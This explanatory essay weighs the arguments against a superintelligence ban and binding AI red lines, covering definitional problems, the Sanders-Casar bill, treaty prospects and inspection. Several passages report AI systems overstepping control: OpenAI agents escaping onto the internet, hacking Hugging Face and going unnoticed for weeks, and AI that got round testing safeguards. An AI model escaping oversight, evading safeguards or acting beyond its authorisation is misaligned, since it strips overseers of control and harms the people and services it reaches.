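# The case against both a superintelligence ban and binding AI red lines

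## The two appeals and who opposes them

In the autumn of 2025, two overlapping groups of scientists, politicians and public figures asked governments to forbid certain kinds of artificial intelligence. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (the Red Lines Call), launched on 22 September during the UN General Assembly in New York, asks states to agree on a list of things that AI must never do or be used for. The Statement on Superintelligence (the Statement), which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October, calls for a prohibition on building AI that outperforms all humans. Neither text has legal force, and both leave it to others to draft any law.

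The opposition comes from think-tank analysts, Trump administration officials, libertarian writers, advocates of open-source AI, and accelerationists, who think faster AI development is good and deliberately slowing it is harmful. Between them, they argue that no law could define what it forbids, that enforcement would give someone dangerous powers, and that a prohibition would do more harm than good, especially if China continued anyway.

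### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on extreme risks from new technology. In an earlier appeal, an open letter published in March 2023, it called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not pause. The Statement is narrower because it does not cover ordinary AI, but it has no end date.

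In a single operative sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would end only once scientists widely agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must hold, so even unanimous expert agreement on safety would not end the prohibition if the public still objected.

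A short preamble, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute used different wording in its launch release, Chase Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (dated 2026 on the institute's site), which says "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but failed at many other tasks might meet this looser definition but not the preamble's.

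The text doesn't specify who would enact the prohibition, how anyone would detect a breach, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. Mowshowitz, who signed it, thinks this is fine. He sees its purpose as creating common knowledge that many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and thinks the detailed policy can come later. He takes the principle to be roughly that, under anything like present conditions, nobody should be allowed to do something with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence.

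Supporters disagree on whether to call it a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a signatory, said in the launch release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But the institute titled its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Most critics have attacked the ban described in that headline, so a defender who relies on Russell's description is defending a milder proposal.

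The signatories drew at least as much attention as the text. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Signatories also included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers behind modern machine learning; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and retired admiral Mike Mullen. By the end of October the institute had counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

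Alongside the Statement, the institute promoted a poll of 2,000 US adults, taken between 29 September and 5 October. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% wanted developers either to hold off on superhuman AI until there is proof that it is safe and controllable, or never to build it at all. Some 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and 5% wanted development to proceed as quickly as possible.

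The 64% combines two answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said never and 34% said only after confirmation that it is safe and controllable. Only the second answer resembles the Statement, which allows for an end to the prohibition. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose the fast option, so it also counts the roughly three in ten who chose neither that option nor a restrictive one. The poll is decent evidence that few Americans want a race but weaker evidence that they support an outright prohibition, and it comes from the campaign's sponsor. In the institute's full survey report (2025), most respondents also expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway.

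### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Red Lines Call. They use "red line" to mean a specific AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. An article on the OECD's AI policy site presents the appeal as the next step after earlier efforts that endorsed the idea of thresholds for intolerable risk, such as the scientists' dialogues and the company commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit.

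The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but it does not specify the lines. The organisers give examples in an accompanying Q&A but say the campaign endorses none in particular, because scientists and diplomats will have to settle the wording.

Some of the example red lines restrict how people use AI. States would forbid handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and deploying systems that lead users to believe they are dealing with a human. Other examples restrict what the systems themselves can do. States would forbid deploying AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, building AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and developing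 any system that its operators cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

The organisers are much more specific than the Statement's sponsors about how their proposal would work. They picture a binding treaty, so that companies cannot escape the rules by moving to a laxer country. National regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations. An international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would independently check that systems from any company or country stay within the red lines.

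More than 200 people had signed by the launch, and the site now lists over 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations. The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed both appeals.

The organisers would accept much less than a treaty by the end of 2026. They suggest either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers from willing countries to open them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November 2026, with little more than five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year.

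### A ceiling on capability and a list of prohibitions

The Statement would forbid developing AI beyond a certain level of capability, whatever its intended use. A red line forbids a particular act or property, and most of the suggested lines apply to systems of any capability. A government that let a crude program launch nuclear missiles would cross a red line without coming close to superintelligence. The Statement alone would not stop a police force from using today's models for mass surveillance. Its prohibition would also end once its two conditions are met, while a red line is meant to be permanent.

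An objection to one appeal may not apply to the other. If legislators cannot define superintelligence, that is a serious problem for the Statement, but it doesn't affect a rule that chatbots must disclose that they are not human. The worry about powerful international inspectors applies directly to the Red Lines Call, whose organisers ask for inspectors. It applies to the Statement only if enforcing a superintelligence ban would require them, which the Statement's critics say it would and several of its supporters deny.

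However, the two appeals overlap on the suggested lines on self-improvement and shutdown. The organisers class these as limits on behaviour, but they restrict what a system is able to do. A line against unauthorised self-improvement would also affect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. This is one way a developer might reach superintelligence. Objections about defining and measuring capability therefore apply to both appeals.

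### The critics

Dean Ball has argued against the Statement in more detail than any other critic here. He made his case in a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, hosted by Liron Shapira and published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He was then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had earlier helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. Ball argued that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, which in practice would cover many systems that people would want. He also argued that researchers cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so some officially approved group would have to keep working while everyone else stopped, and that group would have a monopoly. He doubted that governments would cooperate well enough for a ban to work.

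In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, replied that he had imagined the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

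Ball made the arguments above before he joined OpenAI, a company that a ban would directly restrict. By July 2026 he was its head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

Daniel Castro, now president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, objects mainly to what a ban would sacrifice. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises an article in which he answered "calls to ban" superintelligence without naming either appeal. He later criticised a specific proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Sanders-Casar bill), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he contrasted benefits he called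 already tangible with dangers he called largely speculative.

Among US officials, Sriram Krishnan came closest to answering the Statement itself. He was a White House adviser on AI policy until the end of June 2026 (Reuters, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026). Krishnan endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz objected that Krishnan also expects no human-level AI any time soon, and that if he is right, the prohibition would stop very little for years.

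Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has objected to international control itself. In the week the Red Lines Call launched, he told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios (2025) reported. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he added that policy built around speculative risks entrenches incumbents and raises the danger of "tyrannical control".

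The people who oppose a ban are not a united group. When Ball predicted in July 2026 that the administration would end up creating regulatory risk around the use of Chinese models, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was promoting regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour an established company, in this case OpenAI. Sacks is relevant here more for this suspicion than for an argument about either appeal.

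Libertarian writers have mostly criticised a harsher proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, want governments to criminalise AI research and restrict possession of the chips that train models. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, by air strike if necessary. Reason magazine attacked this programme, contrasting its demands with the pair's assurance that it would make little difference to state power. The Statement includes none of these measures, although Soares signed it.

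Other critics object because they doubt that superintelligence is coming. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist", criticizes a treaty proposed by the campaigner Andrea Miotti.

Open-source advocates want developers to publish their models' trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the models. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so any licensing system is a particular threat to these advocates. They therefore object more to enforcement than to the wording of either appeal.

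Accelerationists reject the aim itself. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published in the magazine Mindplex three days after the Statement appeared, called the Statement futile because the 2023 letter had produced no pause, and dangerous because research would move to China, rogue states and criminals. It also described creating superintelligent "mind children" as humanity's cosmic duty. No safety evidence would make a ban acceptable to someone who holds that view.

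| Critic | What the critic addressed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | The Statement | No workable definition; a ban breeds a monopoly |
| Daniel Castro, ITIF | Calls for a ban in general; the Sanders-Casar bill | Real benefits lost to speculative fears |
| Sriram Krishnan | The Statement | Amounts to stopping AI |
| Michael Kratsios | Global AI governance; risk-focused policy | Centralised control |
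| David Sacks | Ball's remarks on Chinese models | Rules may serve incumbents |
| Reason | Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals | Coercive state power |
| Persuasion | Miotti's proposed treaty | The thing does not exist |
| Mindplex | The Statement | Futile, and helps worse actors |

Published criticism of the Statement is much fuller than that of the Red Lines Call. None of the critics in the table addressed the Call by name. In his UN speech, Kratsios rejected the sort of body that the Call's organisers want, but he was speaking of international control in general. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* is a rare piece that does name the Call, but it makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the signatories left the hard part of defining the lines to governments with competing motives. Any case against binding red lines therefore has to borrow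 arguments about other proposals, and some of those don't apply well to red lines.

People who reject a ban can still support oversight. In the article that ITIF summarised, Castro called for incident monitoring and for audits of high-risk systems instead of a ban.

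## Whether the law can say what is forbidden

Dean Ball accepts that some AI risks call for public policy. His first objection to a superintelligence ban is that it would be hard to draft. In the debate with Max Tegmark that Shapira hosted, he pointed out that governments regulate aircraft and medicines, Tegmark's favourite comparisons, through laws, so a ban would need a statute that defines what is banned. His argument depends mainly on his further claim that any such definition would also cover systems that people would want.

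Ball described a system that has solved all the outstanding problems in mathematics and taken some sciences through a century of progress in five or ten years. It writes better code and reasons better about law than anybody alive. It also speeds up AI research, since computer science is one of the fields in which it can run experiments. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by roughly 2030 without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark. He didn't rule out those dangers, but he considered them less likely than Tegmark does.

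If legislators could not distinguish this system from a dangerous one, Ball expected them to use a cruder cutoff based on model generation. They would allow GPT-6, then decide that GPT-7 was too scary and ban it.

Ball's example doesn't quite work against the Statement's own wording. His system beats everyone at some cognitive tasks, not at essentially all of them, so a ban in the preamble's exact words would leave it legal. But nobody could apply those words in time. The Statement would forbid development, so a company would have to know before or during training whether the ban will cover its model. By the time a model clearly beats everyone at nearly everything, somebody has already built it. Legislators who want to stop it sooner have to set a lower threshold, based on the abilities that arrive first, and those include mathematics, programming and research. So Ball is right about any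 definition that could stop superintelligence before it is built, though not about every definition.

Supporters of a ban can still dispute his example. A system that speeds up AI research is on one of the more likely routes to superintelligence, so they may answer that the law should stop it. Better drafting won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the system is.

### Vague on purpose

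One of Tegmark's two answers to the charge of vagueness is that the Statement is deliberately vague. He argues that people demanded bans on child labour and child pornography before anyone had defined the terms. The blogger Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz similarly defended the text as a statement of intent, not a draft law.

This is a good defence of signing the Statement, since few public appeals include statutory language. It is a much weaker defence of the ban itself. Campaigners against child labour could point to children in mills and mines, so everyone knew what they wanted to stop, and the remaining argument was about where to draw the line. Legislators could set a minimum age, which an inspector could check against a birth certificate. Nobody can point to a superintelligence, and no single number defines one the way age defines a child. The precedents show that a demand for a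 ban can come before a definition of what it covers, but they don't guarantee that a usable definition will follow.

### Defining the harms instead

In the debate, Tegmark argued instead that the law would be easy to write and would not need to define superintelligence. If plausible experts thought a system could cause harm, its developer would have to satisfy an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US medicines regulator. The developer might have to show that the system would not teach terrorists to make biological weapons. For a very powerful system, the developer would have to show that it could keep the system under control. The agency would refuse approval if the developer's case was not convincing.

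Tegmark illustrated the idea with thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. A special ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without arms and legs would be a dumb rule, he said, because the next drug might leave a baby without kidneys. Regulators instead ask the company for trials that measure all the side effects, and independent experts weigh these against the benefits. Tegmark wrongly said that America had more than a hundred thousand victims. The US regulator never approved thalidomide for morning sickness, and the great majority of victims were born elsewhere. The real history supports his argument better, because an official who kept asking for more safety data kept the drug off the American market before doctors had linked it to birth defects.

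Ball replied that Tegmark had moved from proposing a ban to proposing licensing, in which a developer needs official approval before building or releasing a model. Tegmark didn't dispute this and said his idea was "very much inspired by how we do it for other tech".

Ball was mostly right. An approval rule works as a ban as long as nobody can pass, and Tegmark thinks scientists currently have no clue how to control something vastly smarter than people. But a regulator could approve a system on evidence of safety alone, so the rule drops the Statement's separate condition of strong public buy-in and replaces broad scientific consensus with the judgment of the agency's experts. The rule would also cover systems far less capable than superintelligence, since plenty of plausible experts think existing models could cause harm.

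Licensing doesn't remove the problem of definition either, because the law would then have to define "under control", which is also hard. Ball said that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, for instance that the chemistry of a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He couldn't see what the equivalent statements would be for something as general as an AI model. Tegmark answered that a company building a nuclear reactor must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and can then use whatever design achieves it. That shows a regulator can set a target for a whole system. But engineers can do the calculation because they understand how reactors fail, and nobody has a comparable method for calculating the chance of losing control of an AI system.

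An unclear standard does less harm under licensing, where it leads to a refusal or a delay for the developer, than under a criminal ban, where it can send someone to prison. A criminal ban therefore needs much clearer wording.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Critics got a proposed statute to examine on 23 September 2026, when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. They had announced it on 3 September, before its text was ready. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

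The bill would permanently outlaw building or deploying superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

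The threshold for the pause is clear, since a company can count the operations in a training run. But it is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Although Ball feared a threshold set two model generations ahead, the bill's sponsors chose one that was several years out of date. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023.

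The definition of superintelligence is harder to apply, and it seems to have changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. The earlier wording comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| The Statement's preamble, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
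| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so; or AI able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Bill as introduced, 23 September 2026, in Stan's account | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks; or AI able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

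The summary would have covered AI that merely matches people, which is close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals human reasoning in every area. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary's wording, he would have come close to admitting that OpenAI had broken the ban.

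Cappelletti and Roll Call agree with Stan that the introduced bill covers systems that exceed human cognition. This is narrower than the summary, but the threshold is still far lower than the Statement's. The reported wording doesn't specify whether systems are to be compared with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field, and the gap between those two is very large.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposed the bill on the day it was announced. He had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad. He also thought the sponsors were naive about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability,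 and warned that authoritarians could game the rules. He was responding to the earlier wording, and the later version partly addresses his complaint about breadth. It does not solve the benchmark problem, because officials enforcing the definition would still have to choose the domains, the tests and the people to compare models against, and each choice could change whether a model is banned.

Marcus preferred language from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It would allow narrow tools and models well below the frontier, but developers could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus liked this because it gives companies a high standard to aim for, whereas only an act of Congress could undo the ban. Aguirre's language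 is a more careful form of Tegmark's approval rule, and people close to the Statement tend to end up with licensing when they try to write operative language.

### The precursor list

The broadest part of the bill is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen reported in Reason in November 2026 that the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the ban on deployment covers a company's internal use.

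The list begins with the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another item is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. According to Roll Call, Casar's examples were systems that help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign to watch for, but Casar presented the list as a ban, and Schlangen reads it the same way.

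Schlangen's main argument is that, if the sponsors are right about today's models, their bill would outlaw models that the leading laboratories already run. The sponsors claimed in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen allowed that people could debate whether current models "greatly" accelerate research, but thought that "automate" needs no such qualifier.

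The *Technical primer* published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It treats full automation, with no human intervention, as a further step, which it calls recursive self-improvement. A defence lawyer could argue that existing models automate only parts of the research process.

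The words about acceleration are harder to evade. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used METR's findings to argue that Anthropic had already crossed it. A court could use the same threshold to interpret "greatly accelerate".

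Schlangen is therefore probably right that the bill covers current models. That makes it too broad rather than too vague, because the text on AI research is clear enough for a reader to see what it covers. The sponsors may not regard this breadth as a mistake, since they cite the same abilities as their reason for acting. But the breadth is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI and with his hopes for medical breakthroughs, because the general-purpose models that might help with medicine also write code and speed up research.

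Other items are vague. Read literally, a capacity to deceive humans would cover a poker program that bluffs. Schlangen points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. Yet when an interviewer asked Casar in November how a narrower ban on self-improvement of this kind would work, he referred back to this bill.

Loose wording matters more because the penalties are severe. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and in their summary they promised offending companies the "corporate death penalty". Schlangen adds that criminal liability would extend to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer would then have to worry that a model might turn out to have a listed trait after training. American courts can strike down a criminal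 law that fails to give people fair notice of what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence would be an obvious one to challenge on those grounds.

### One model under four rules

A frontier model of late 2026 that proves major theorems and writes most of its laboratory's code already has much of the capability Ball expected by 2030.

The model is not superintelligence under the Statement's definition. The researchers whom AISI describes still choose the problems and judge the results, presumably because they do this better than the model. One large area of human advantage is enough to show that the model does not outperform humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". This is clear today because the model is still some way short of the definition. It would become less clear as humans kept an advantage in fewer tasks, because nobody has listed the tasks or decided how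 many exceptions "essentially" allows.

The model is almost certainly illegal under the Sanders-Casar bill, though perhaps not for being superintelligent. It is unclear whether it meets the main definition, because it probably beats an average adult in most domains but loses to the best specialists in many of them. It is also unclear whether the clause about disempowering humanity applies, because nobody can test that ability by letting a model try. The precursor ban applies either way, because a model that writes most of a laboratory's code accelerates AI research.

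The Red Lines Call's organisers suggest a line against AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. If staff ordered the work on the model's successor, the laboratory has a good case that it did not cross the line. But it is unclear how detailed an authorisation must be. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A manager who approves a month of such work has authorised the work as a whole, but perhaps not each improvement. If the word "can" means that the line forbids the ability itself, a model that would improve itself once someone removed its restrictions may also cross the line, even if it has never improved itself.

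Another suggested red line would forbid systems that their operators cannot shut down immediately if they lose control. A model that runs only on its developer's servers passes if the switch works and somebody knows to use it, but the developer may not notice the loss of control right away. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a case from July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and the company took nearly two weeks to discover it. A drafter would have to decide whether "immediately" is measured from the loss of control or from its discovery. Whether an open-weight version of the same model passes would depend on who counts as the operator, because each user can shut down their own copy but the developer cannot shut down everyone else's.

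These gaps are real, but legislators can close them by turning both lines into duties on the developer, which they can't do for superintelligence. A named person would have to sign off on each training run, and the company would have to regularly test its shutdown procedure and monitor its agents. An inspector can check a signature or watch a test without deciding how intelligent the model is. The definition objection hardly arises for the suggested lines on how people use AI, such as keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions. The objection is therefore much weaker against red lines than against a capability ceiling.

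However, the clearer wording would let a laboratory that kept perfect records authorise every step towards superintelligence without crossing the self-improvement line.

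## Who would enforce a prohibition, and with what powers

Critics of a ban tend to claim both that nobody could enforce it and that enforcing it would be dangerous. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Dean Ball warned that a ban could produce a global cartel, then within a few sentences doubted that governments would cooperate well enough to have a ban at all. These claims are in tension, because governments that can't cooperate will never create the global authority that critics fear. And an authority powerful enough to be dangerous could probably enforce the ban.

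A critic can still consistently argue that weak enforcement would let cheats through and that enforcement strong enough to catch them would be too dangerous to accept. This argument assumes that no level of enforcement in between would be good enough. A single agency could also be both too weak and too dangerous, if it had great power over the companies that gave it access and none over a project that hid from it.

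### A treaty without the United States

An international ban would achieve little without the United States, because American companies build many of the leading models. Each party would also need a way to verify that the others are complying, because a government that suspects a rival of secretly continuing development has a strong reason to do the same.

The Trump administration has refused to take part in global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios rejected it at the UN in September 2025 and called existential risk an "ideological fixation", as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. In New Delhi in February 2026, he told other governments that AI governance must be local and warned them against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By that standard, a treaty would be symbolic without inspectors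 and a sacrifice of self-determination with them, so it is hard to see what kind he could accept.

The position had not softened by the next General Assembly. Donald Trump told the Assembly on 22 September 2026 that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). A day later, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

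This makes a treaty very unlikely under the current administration, but it doesn't show that a treaty would fail if the United States joined. Kratsios objects to international control itself, so better verification would not change his mind, though a later president might not share his objection. Even this administration has become more willing to cooperate on accidents. In 2025 Axios wrote that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on AI disasters. By October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). However, two governments can warn each other about accidents without admitting inspectors or giving anything up.

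### What came of the end-of-2026 deadline

In early December 2026, the binding agreement that the Red Lines Call wanted by the end of the year is not in sight.

Governments came closest in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany and Canada took part and the United States abstained (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Roytburg adds that China abstained too. The appeal is close to the joint statement that the Red Lines Call's organisers had said they would settle for. But mandatory testing differs from a list of prohibitions, since a regulator can test a model without having decided which results would make it illegal.

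*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and AI companies made a softer pledge in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents.

Talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent for red lines. Diplomats have discussed these weapons at the UN for more than a decade, even though a specific military use should be easier to describe in a treaty than superintelligence. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the latest round in Geneva ended on 21 November without firm rules, and that delegates agreed to talk for two more years. Clear wording evidently isn't enough to secure agreement when governments want to keep the option a red line would remove.

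The next attempt will miss the deadline by design. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
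- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails forbids a particular use or behaviour, despite the talk of a line in the sand. The guardrail on stepping in resembles the suggested red line on systems that cannot be shut down, but Burnham's office attaches no penalty to it. Britain intends to seek this agreement before passing its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it will have no statute to offer other countries as a model.

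The plan also faces the problem that stopped the earlier efforts. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's coverage, mentions American reservations, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. In September 2026 the G20's members, including China, approved American-backed guidelines that favour flexible governance and warn against strict rules, according to *The G20 Bets On Light‑Touch AI Rules* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed.

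Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggested in March that rapid progress might become politically possible only after a crisis. The following months partly tested this idea. The OpenAI agents that got loose in July hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The Security Council then held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the 21 countries cited AI systems that had got round testing safeguards. The incidents led governments to meet and make appeals, but not to accept binding rules.

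### What inspectors would have to look at

Suppose the major powers signed a ban. The largest training runs would be the easiest to inspect. They need many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use enough electricity to be hard to hide. A few companies own most of these chips, so inspectors could count them, check what they are running and leave everyone else alone.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing an indefinite pause on the biggest AI training runs would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). He was replying to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and called for such a pause at the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2026. Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would let companies keep selling access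 to their existing models.

Hodak's objection seems exaggerated for the first years of a pause. Watching a few dozen large data centres is intrusive for their owners, but it isn't surveillance of a population. The objection gets stronger with time, because as training gets more efficient, a pause on the biggest runs would gradually stop covering the dangerous ones. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting smaller sites, with no end date if the pause is indefinite. Hendrycks's exemptions add to the work, because a company can use many of the same chips to serve customers or to train a new model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are used for as well as where they are.

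Open-weight models are even harder to police, because anyone with suitable hardware can remove the safeguards with some further training and run the result in private. Under a ban, people could still improve a published model at sites too small for inspectors to notice. Red lines would also be hard to enforce, because a model that passed every test at release may be modified to help with a forbidden task a week later.

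Some red lines would be much harder to enforce than others. Open weights hardly affect a rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since only nuclear-armed states could break it, but they matter a great deal for a rule against passing off a chatbot as a human, which any fraudster could break at home. Governments already ban many things that people can do at home, and catch only some of the offenders. That is tolerable for fraud, but much less so for a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone misused it. A regulator would have to act before the developer published such a system.

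Ball drew a different lesson from this difficulty, saying that "bits" are very hard to regulate and that governments should look for chokepoints in the physical world. His example was biology, where a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used. This is a good way to enforce one of the suggested red lines without inspecting any AI. But chips and data centres are physical too, so his reasoning also partly supports the kind of enforcement Hendrycks would need.

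### Ball's argument about monopoly

Ball worries mainly about the power a ban would give to whoever does the safety research, rather than to inspectors. He thinks researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building much of it and studying it under constraint, which a ban would stop ordinary companies from doing. But the Statement's prohibition ends only once scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely, so somebody has to produce the evidence. Ball expects governments to authorise a special group to continue the work. That group would have a monopoly, and might amount to "a global governmental cartel of some kind".

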